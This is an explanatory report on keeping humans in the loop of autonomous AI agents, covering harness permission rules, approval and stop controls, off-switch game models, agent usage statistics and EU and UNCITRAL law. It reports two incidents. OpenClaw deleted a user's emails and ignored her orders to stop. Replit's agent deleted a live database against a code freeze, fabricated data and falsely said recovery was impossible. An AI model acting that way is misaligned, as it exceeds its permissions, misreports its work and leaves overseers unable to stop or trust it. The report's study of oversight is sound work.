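# Keeping People in the Loop of Autonomous AI Agents: Visibility, Intervention and the Cost to Automation

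## What an agent does and where a person can stand in its loop

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on the world. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can go from one step to the next without asking anyone. With access to an email account, a company database or a payment service, it can send messages, change records or pay bills. Human oversight of agents covers the ways people follow this activity and approve, correct or stop it.

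Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces to several older fields. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to keep an automated system from doing harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was a person who authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning it was someone whose labels and feedback trained a model. The user of an agent now has all of these jobs. The phrase has also become looser. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* applied it to an assistant that needs prompting, an agent that hands over the controls at key moments, and a checker who reviews finished work. These arrangements give a person very different amounts of control.

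A company that buys parts from a few hundred suppliers might give some of the work to a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' messages, prepares orders and pays invoices. In its simpler form, the agent works in a web browser alongside the purchasing employee who gave it the task and who can watch the pages it opens.

### The cycle

The agent is built around a language model, which produces text and cannot by itself open a page or move money. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns text into actions, and a purchasing agent can work the same way. Software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for a single action, such as fetching an invoice from a supplier's website. The software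 carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a final message and control returns to the user.

One such turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so an employee who typed a single sentence may come back to hundreds of completed actions. The main product is what those actions changed, rather than the closing message. With Codex, as Bolin points out, this is often the code on the user's machine. With the purchasing agent, it is an order in a supplier's system and money gone from an account. An employee who reads only "I have paid the three outstanding invoices" has not yet looked at the payments themselves.

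Much of the control that people have over agents lies between the model's request and its execution. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, describes the harness's tasks in order. It separates tool calls from ordinary text in the model's output, applies permission rules, executes what the rules allow, returns the result to the model and saves the sequence. Without permission rules, destructive requests go straight through, and the agent can run indefinitely if the number of cycles has no limit. The saved sequence, called the trace, records the agent's steps with tool calls, inputs and results, and nobody can reconstruct what happened without it.

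The protection covers only the tools whose software enforces it. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off area with limits on files and network access. Bolin notes that tools from other providers fall outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits. A purchasing agent could likewise have a strict rule on its payment tool but none on its email tool, which it could use to tell a supplier "go ahead and ship".

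### Four places to enter

A person can enter this cycle before the task starts, before a particular action, during the run, or afterwards.

Before the task, the person sets limits. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes settings that let users mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. An agent might, for example, read a calendar freely but have to ask before it sends an invitation. The purchasing department might let its agent read all supplier mail, require approval for payments and block any change to a supplier's bank details. The person can also review the agent's whole plan before it starts, which is called plan approval. Anthropic's coding product lets the user edit the plan as well as accept it. Both methods require the person to foresee what will matter, and someone could approve a plan to "pay all invoices due this week" without realizing that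 one of the invoices is false.

Before a tool call runs, the harness can pause the agent and show an approval prompt, a message asking a person to allow or refuse that one action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pausing before every potentially consequential action from pausing only on certain signs of risk, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. According to Axios, OpenAI's early web agent Operator went beyond asking for approval and gave the browser back to the user to type in passwords or card details. A long run of mostly harmless prompts wears down a person's attention, an effect called approval fatigue.

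During the run, a person can watch and interrupt, and the agent can stop to ask a question. Anthropic reports that users interrupt its model Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in with them roughly twice as often. This is an encouraging result of training, but it means that the extra contact on complex tasks depends mostly on the model's judgement about when to ask, and a model that has misread the task may not ask.

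After the agent has acted, a person can read the trace, undo what can still be undone and change the settings for next time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who did this kind of review for three months. Each tutor read at least five logs a week of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on the assistant's answers. The project used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. This kind of review can improve later conversations, but it doesn't help a student who has already received a wrong answer or a company that has already paid the wrong account.

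Designers choose how often a person enters an agent's loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before human intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Ten steps is few compared with the hundreds of calls that one Codex turn can include, which shows that many organisations have chosen to keep people closely involved.

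### Gates, switches and the person who holds them

In a strict human-in-the-loop design, the agent cannot take certain steps until a person decides. In a human-on-the-loop design, the agent proceeds by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Suppose the purchasing agent has prepared a payment of €9,000 and the employee has gone home ill. The supplier goes unpaid if the payment has to wait for a click, but is paid if the payment goes out at five o'clock unless someone cancels it. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two designs, whereas an older scale of automation put them on neighbouring levels, as though the second were only slightly more automatic.

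One agent can combine both, with a gate on payments and a switch on order drafting, so it makes little sense to call a whole product "human in the loop" without naming the actions that wait for a person. Some writers add a third position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, like a finance director who reads monthly totals. This arrangement can handle large volumes, but harm in an individual case is discovered late.

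Researchers disagree about whether a gate counts as oversight. Baum and Laux argue that oversight proper belongs on the loop, because a person who must act for the process to run is part of the process. Faas and colleagues agree, and add that a gate provides no oversight when people approve things routinely. They are right about routine approval, but gates are still needed because an attentive person at a gate can refuse a false invoice before any money moves, while someone watching from outside may be too slow to stop the payment.

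In a user-in-the-loop design, the person who sees and decides is the one the agent works for, not a separate reviewer. How much that user decides can vary widely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out five roles for the user and argue that the choice among them is independent of how capable the agent is. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. The table applies their roles to the purchasing agent.

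| User's role | Control the user keeps | With the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The employee writes the order and the agent suggests a part number |
| Collaborator | Shares the work, can edit the agent's part or take it over | The employee negotiates prices while the agent compares delivery dates |
| Consultant | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the month's orders and asks which supplier the employee prefers |
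| Approver | Answers when the agent meets an obstacle or a consequential action | The agent orders by itself and asks before it pays |
| Observer | Reads logs and has an emergency off-switch | The agent orders and pays; the employee reads the record |

### User and overseer in one person

In many workplaces, one person uses a system and another oversees it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the layer where the task gets done from the layer that monitors it. In its example, a radiologist reads scans with an AI tool and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. With agents, the same person tends to do both jobs. Mitchell and colleagues observe that an agent's user pursues their own goal while also having to grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee consequences.

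The roles of user and overseer conflict. The employee in the purchasing department has forty invoices to clear. As a user, the employee wants them paid by Friday, but as an overseer ought to hold back the one with a new bank account number and telephone the supplier. The call takes the employee twenty minutes, while the company would bear most of the loss from a fraudulent payment. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit when its output is approved.

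Separation also has a drawback, because an outside reviewer would have to find out what the department ordered and whether the goods came, which the employee already knows. Where the user is the only practical overseer, Baum and Laux suggest an independent check at another level. Here, an accountant from outside the department could examine a sample of payments. The conflict is also much weaker when the user bears the loss, as when people let an agent spend their own money.

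### Being informed, understanding, and having the power to act

Visibility is a person's ability to know what an agent has done, is doing and is about to do, in time to act on it. Designers often treat a display of the agent's activity as if it settled the matter, but a person can receive information without understanding it, and can understand it perfectly without any means to intervene. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make a similar division. They require an overseer to have "epistemic access", meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, and "causal power", meaning the ability to change it. (They add self-control and fitting intentions, which is where tired or conflicted reviewers fall short.)

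The purchasing agent can supply a case of each ability on its own:

- **Informed only.** A new clerk receives the agent's complete trace every morning, thousands of lines of page requests and field values, after the payments have cleared. Nothing is missing from it, but the clerk cannot interpret it and cannot recall the money.
- **Understanding only.** A former buyer, now in another department, knows every supplier and would spot a false account number at a glance. Nobody sends this person the agent's records, and they have no access to the payment system.
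- **Power only.** A night-shift administrator can shut the agent down with one command. The administrator's screen shows a running process and nothing about invoices, and purchasing is not the administrator's field.

An incident in February 2026 shows that a person can see and understand what an agent is doing and still lack the power to stop it. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI assistant that ran on Yue's own computer and took orders by chat. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in Yue's inbox anyway. Yue saw this on a phone, understood what was happening and ordered the agent to stop, without effect. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the deletions ended only when Yue reached the computer and killed every process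 on it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Yue's instruction to confirm was text for the model to follow, and evidently no rule in the harness blocked the deletions until a person approved them. The orders to stop were also just text. Stopping the agent required acting on the software that ran the cycle, which was possible only from one particular desk. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a malfunctioning stop button. A chat window that cannot halt the agent is another example. Gaube and colleagues warn that arrangements of this kind create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

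Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Killing the processes didn't bring back the messages already gone. The purchasing department may be able to cancel an order the same afternoon, but a completed bank transfer can be hard to get back, so a stop button that works well for orders may come too late for payments.

### The purchasing agent without a browser

In its second form, the purchasing agent uses no browser and works through a direct integration, a connection between two organisations' systems or agents that runs with no user present. It exchanges messages with a supplier's system, which may itself run an agent. The supplier's system quotes a price, the purchasing agent accepts it, the supplier's system sends an invoice and the purchasing agent pays. Zhou and colleagues survey the protocols, or shared message formats, for these exchanges. Among them, A2A lets an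 agent find out what another agent offers, hand it a task and follow its progress. UCP standardises catalogues and checkout, and AP2 covers payments, with signed records of what the buyer has authorised.

The cycle of model, tool call and result is the same as before, and a person could still enter it at any of the four places. But the browser already gave the employee some of that access, because the pages were on the screen and the employee could take over the mouse. Between two systems there is no page to look at, so the company has to build every view and pause.

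Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. By this definition, a user can approve an order that no person has seen, as when the company's planning software asks the purchasing agent for 500 valves and later confirms the price.

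## Why being able to see and stop an agent matters for trust

People can miss what an agent does even while they are working with it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the agent deleted his live database anyway (Nolan, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, 2025). He had told it not to change any code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025) and to show him all proposed changes first (SFist, 2025).

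Lemkin should have seen the deletion before it happened, but he learned of it afterwards, from the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent admitted only when pushed that it had run database commands without permission. By Lemkin's account, it had also fabricated reports and user data. It also stated, falsely, that the data could not be recovered. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, and Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried it, against the agent's advice, and recovered everything. In a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible.

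### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent, and trustworthiness is whether the agent merits that reliance. In Lemkin's case, the two did not match on two occasions. Before the deletion, he trusted the agent with live data, although evidently no barrier enforced his freeze. Afterwards, he believed the data was gone for good, but the service could restore it.

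Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and notes that someone who says they trust a system may still use their own judgement, for instance because they will have to answer for the result. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) also cites evidence that reported trust and actual reliance can differ. People's questionnaire answers about an agent may therefore not match their logged use of it.

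Seeing what an agent does gives people evidence for deciding how much to trust it. It doesn't make the agent itself more reliable. A purchasing agent that would pay one false invoice in fifty prepares the same payments whether or not anyone is watching. But if an employee sees each payment before it goes out and can refuse it, the company relies on both the agent and the employee, who together can be trustworthy even if the agent alone is not.

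### What an agent gains by waiting

A stop button is only useful if the agent leaves it working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small mathematical model to study when an agent would have a reason to do so. In the model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, who knows what U is, but the robot itself is unsure.

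Suppose the human is rational and allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting then yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is an average of E[max(U, 0)]. (E stands for the expected value, the average over everything the robot considers possible.) A robot that doesn't wait has to choose before it learns U. Acting brings E[U] on average and switching off brings 0, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference:

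Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of U and at least 0. It is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

Suppose the purchasing agent receives an invoice for €9,000. If the invoice is genuine, paying today earns a discount of €200. If it is false, the company loses €9,000. The agent estimates a 2% chance that it is false. Paying without asking is worth 0.98 × 200 − 0.02 × 9,000 = 196 − 180 = €16 on average, so an agent acting alone would pay. If the agent waits for an employee who can tell whether the invoice is genuine, the company keeps the average gain of €196 and avoids the average loss of €180. Deferring is therefore worth 196 − 16 = €180 more per invoice than paying without asking.

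The gain from waiting depends on how uncertain the agent is. If it puts the chance of a false invoice at one in a thousand, it expects to gain only €9 by waiting, and if it is certain, it expects to gain nothing. An agent that is wrongly confident therefore has little reason to ask when it most needs to. Designers can't fix this by making the agent doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

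### When the person makes mistakes

Real reviewers let some false invoices through and refuse some genuine ones. The catch rate, c, is the share of false invoices that the employee refuses, and the wrongful refusal rate, w, is the share of genuine ones refused. Deferring to the employee then brings in 196 × (1 − w) and loses 180 × (1 − c). The agent could earn €16 without asking, so the value of deferring is the difference minus that €16, or Δ = 180c − 196w.

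| Employee | Catch rate | Wrongful refusal rate | Value of deferring, per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | €180 |
| Attentive | 70% | 5% | €116 |
| Distracted | 20% | 2% | €32 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | €0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | −€8 |

If the employee decides by tossing a coin, an agent that cared only about the company's money would do better to bypass the employee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, in which it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach.

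Their general result covers a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions follow the real value of the action, but not when the human overrules the robot more or less at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error, and reduced the robot's choice to five statistics.

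The original model overestimates reviewers in one respect. It assumes that people err mainly when little is at stake, so someone who wrongly refuses the €200 discount about one time in eight would almost never approve a €9,000 loss. But a false invoice gets through because it looks like all the others, and the size of the loss doesn't alert an employee who can't see that anything is wrong. The catch rate depends heavily on what the employee can see, and measured rates are often far from perfect.

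A rule in the harness can remove the agent's choice by holding every payment for approval. The agent's incentive still matters, because an agent with a reason to avoid the rule may find a route the rule doesn't cover, such as its email tool.

### When the agent knows more than the person

The off-switch game assumes the human has all the facts, but an employee looking at an approval prompt rarely does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the person and the agent still want the same outcome and reason perfectly, but each sees only part of the situation.

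In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
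| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. For a person on version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so they agree. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and agrees only on version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The agent therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person in the best possible arrangement.

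Garber and colleagues prove that an agent may defer less to a person who has more information. If the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows, always deferring is optimal. Short of that, more information can increase or decrease deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks a person who sees only the first digit of the version number, and the pair's average payoff is 1. When the person can see the full number, the best arrangement raises the average payoff to 4/3, and the agent asks about only one of the two kinds of code.

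Letting the agent tell the person more can backfire in the same way. The paper constructs cases in which adding one possible message makes an agent that always deferred almost never defer. Constant deference is guaranteed to be optimal again only if the agent can communicate everything it has observed.

More information can never lower the payoff of a perfectly rational pair, so the agent that asks less is serving the person better by the model's own measure. Even this guarantee fails if the person ignores what a request reveals, as busy people may well do. The proofs show that such cases exist, not that they are common, and they assume a single decision and that reviewing takes no time or effort. Even so, the lesson for designers is that a better display is worth having but does not justify letting the agent decide for itself when to ask. The payoff may also leave out things that people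 care about, such as having a say before something goes out in their name.

### What control does to people's willingness to rely

People are much more willing to use an imperfect system when they have a little control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how real students had scored on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely, 73% did.

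A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's output. When they could not adjust it, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Two percentiles corrects little of a typical error of 17.5, so people were responding to having some control, almost regardless of how much it could correct.

In a third experiment, with 818 people, some first had to use the model's forecasts as they stood while others could adjust them. When everyone later chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust now took the model without any changes, against 12% of the others. (Part of this gap may come from feedback: the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so never learned how poor these would have been.)

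Dietvorst and colleagues regard this as good news, and in their experiments it was, because the model beat most people and those who used it earned more. The finding is more worrying for agents, because if a token control raises trust about as much as a real one, a company can gain users' trust with a stop button that barely works. The experiments only tested forecasts, though, whereas an agent can do direct damage, such as deleting a database.

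He and colleagues gave 248 people a simulated agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in each stage. Taking part improved the results by helping users repair flawed plans and catch errors in execution, but it did not help them judge when to trust the agent, probably because wrong plans often looked plausible. Taking part also added mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and sometimes made a good plan worse.

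People want more control over some actions than others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email. After each task, the students rated their trust in the assistant and their wish to be asked first on scales from 1 to 5. For four of the tasks (finding a file, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission), trust averaged between 3.80 and 3.95, and the wish to be asked averaged between 2.40 and 2.85. For the fifth, an email to a professor that the agent sent without a preview, trust averaged 3.10 and the wish to be asked averaged 4.65.

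The stakes can't explain this, since the researchers had designed the assignment check as the riskiest task. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, and the student made the final decision. The email went to another person, and the student couldn't take it back. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without their approval. One had explicitly asked the agent to send it and still expected to read it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work well but regrets that it acted without permission.

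Twenty students from one university are a small and unusual group, and the email task differed from the others in several ways at once. No student used a version of the agent with a preview, so the study can't show how much trust a preview would have restored. It does indicate that these students wanted a preview, which accuracy alone would not have given them. Lemkin had also asked to see changes before they were made, whether or not they were good.

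### What users do as they gain experience

Usage logs show how people use such controls outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports on the largest published set, which covers both the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and software that customers build on its models. Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%.

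Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but less reassuring explanations also fit the numbers. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Without those prompts, users can object only by interrupting, so the interruption rate could rise even if they were paying less attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Finally, the figures cover only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 were very heavy users and may have differed from the rest from the start.

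Users mostly interrupt agents for mundane reasons. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

On complex tasks, the agent pauses on its own more often than users interrupt it. Of the agent's pauses, 35% are to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to ask for approval before an action. These pauses can reveal a misunderstanding that the user could not have noticed. However, Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

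Anthropic examined nearly a million individual tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At this average rate, an agent that makes 300 tool calls in one task would take two or three irreversible actions. Because the share is so low, it is practical to require approval for just these actions.

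Anthropic's model made these classifications and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. The company could not always tell real actions from tests, or see checks its customers made later. The data come from a single provider over a few months, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see if it works. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to look different, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

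Anthropic concludes that people need to be in a position to intervene, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells the agent and benefits from less friction, but its argument is sound for the great majority of actions, which can be undone, and much weaker for the 0.8% that cannot.

### Would better-aligned models make oversight unnecessary?

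Human checks may become a waste of time if developers can train agents to do what people actually want. The invoice example gives this objection some support, because as the agent improves, a mediocre reviewer can start to cause more harm than they prevent. Suppose the purchasing agent gets so good at screening that only one in a thousand of the invoices it proposes to pay is false. Deferring is then worth about 9c − 200w, so even an employee who catches every false invoice does more harm than good if they refuse more than about 4.5% of the genuine ones.

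Mitchell and colleagues reply that the objection relies on future progress that nobody has yet demonstrated, while companies are using agents now. They add that a perfect agent is not a realistic goal, because a system flexible enough to serve many people will have users whose needs conflict.

Their other reply is that the training meant to replace oversight may depend on the quality of that oversight. Developers often train models on people's ratings and approvals, and people tend to prefer fluent, confident and agreeable answers, including those that make them less sceptical. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour agents that are easy to approve. This is a serious problem for aligning models through user approval, but less so for methods that test a model's actions against known right answers.

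The objection also overlooks reasons for oversight that remain even when an agent has exactly the right goals. The agent can still lack a fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in their own model, a robot that knows precisely what the human wants may choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. Similarly, an employee may know that the valves on the invoice never arrived, but even a well-aligned agent can't know this if nobody has recorded it. The students who wanted to read their email before it went out had another reason, which had little to do with the agent's competence.

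So better models are a good reason to ask people for approval less often, but not to remove their ability to see what the agent is doing and stop it, partly because someone has to compare the agent's payments with what the company owed to arrive at the figure of one false invoice in a thousand. Mitchell and colleagues similarly accept training on approvals only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure. They also argue that long use of such systems erodes the skills overseers need, which would make that audit harder. In the purchasing department, the audit would mean checking paid invoices against delivery records, because counting the employee's approvals wouldn't show whether the invoices were correct.

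## What laws and official frameworks require people to see and control

A company that checks its agent's payments against delivery records usually does so by choice. The EU's detailed rules on human oversight cover AI that affects people's safety, jobs, credit, schooling or liberty, so they normally don't apply to an agent that buys valves from other companies. Contract law does apply, but it determines who pays for a mistaken order and doesn't require anyone to review the order first. Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents, but it is voluntary.

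### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are built into products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The Act distinguishes a system's developer (the provider) from the organisation that uses it (the deployer), according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, adds a rule for decisions a machine makes about a person.

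| Provision | Who must be informed | What they must be able to see | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Identify risks and follow the system's operation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person who oversees the system | Its abilities and limits, signs of malfunction, and how to interpret its output | Disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system |
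| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | How the system performs against the provider's instructions | Suspend its use and report risks |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Workers and their representatives | That the employer is about to use a high-risk system at work | Nothing further under this article |
| AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | People affected by certain decisions | That the deployer used such a system, and the main elements of the decision | Obtain an explanation |
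| GDPR, Article 22 | A person about whom a machine alone has decided | The logic involved, under the GDPR's information rules | Have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision |

Article 14 requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which compares such rules across countries, notes that a Chinese framework also calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. The chat window in which Summer Yue told OpenClaw to stop would probably not meet this standard.

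Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As far as Article 14 is concerned, an agent that screens job applications could reject candidates by itself if a competent person can follow its work, reverse a rejection and stop the agent.

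Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as the rejection of a job application can. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene.

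An employer cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve automated rejections without reviewing them. Guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it, even if the lender formally makes the final choice.

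The logging rules are less demanding than they look. They cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, which may be much less than a full trace. Providers and deployers only have to keep the logs they control, so a company that rents an agent may hold only part of the record. The six-month retention period is also short for some kinds of harm, since a company could lawfully delete a log before an annual audit reveals a wrong decision.

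Under Article 26, the deployer must also assign oversight to people who have competence, training, authority and support. That would rule out the night-shift administrator, who can shut down the purchasing agent but doesn't know purchasing.

Most of the AI Act's duties in the table do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Leaseurope, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

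Cobalt notes that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act kept their original date of 2 August 2026. One of them requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty does apply to the purchasing agent. If it emails a supplier's sales clerk, the clerk should be able to tell that an AI wrote the message.

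### Agents that fall outside

The AI Act does not require a human overseer, log or stop button for the purchasing agent, because buying valves is not on the Annex III list. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the supplier no right to a human reviewer, since an order from one company to another is not a decision about a person. The same is true of most coding agents, including one that deletes a live database. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes, such as sorting their private email, don't count as deployers under the AI Act.

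The Act classifies systems by the danger they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A system isn't high-risk just because it makes large payments or takes actions that are hard to undo. This is partly reasonable, because a company that may lose €9,000 of its own money already has a reason to be careful. But it means compliance with the Act isn't evidence that anyone is watching the agent's payments.

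A new task can bring the same agent under the rules. If the purchasing department asks it to choose among freelance engineers, it may be selecting people for work, which Annex III covers. Annex III also covers assessing a person's creditworthiness, so it applies if the agent rates the credit of a self-employed supplier. A company that gives a general-purpose agent either job can also take on the heavier duties of a provider, because it has changed the system's intended purpose. A self-employed supplier is also a person under the GDPR, so an agent that removes one from the approved list by itself may be making a decision that Article 22 restricts. A single legal check at the time of purchase can miss all of this, so the check needs to be repeated when the agent's tasks change.

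### Who is bound by an order that nobody read

Suppose the planning software calls for 500 valves at €40 each, but the purchasing agent orders 5,000. The bill is €200,000 instead of €20,000. The supplier's system accepts the order within a second, and no employee of either company sees it until the valves arrive.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), addresses this situation. It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the systems did (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the two companies have agreed on a procedure for attributing orders, Article 7 applies that procedure. Otherwise, the order belongs to the company that used the agent to place it. The company cannot disown the order merely because the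 outcome was unexpected.

Article 8 offers a way out, but a narrow one. The supplier may not rely on the order if two conditions both hold:

1. The buyer could not reasonably have expected its agent to act this way.
2. The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

The buyer might fail on the first condition if its own records show that the agent has misread quantities before. The second condition is harder. Nobody at the supplier read the order, so the dispute would probably depend on what the supplier could reasonably be expected to have known. An order for 5,000 valves may suggest that the customer is building a new plant, but an order for 500,000 from a company that has never bought more than 600 ought to make any supplier suspicious. A court could well decide that the supplier's system should have caught it. UNCITRAL included Article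 8 for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions, and other countries can adopt the rest of the law without it.

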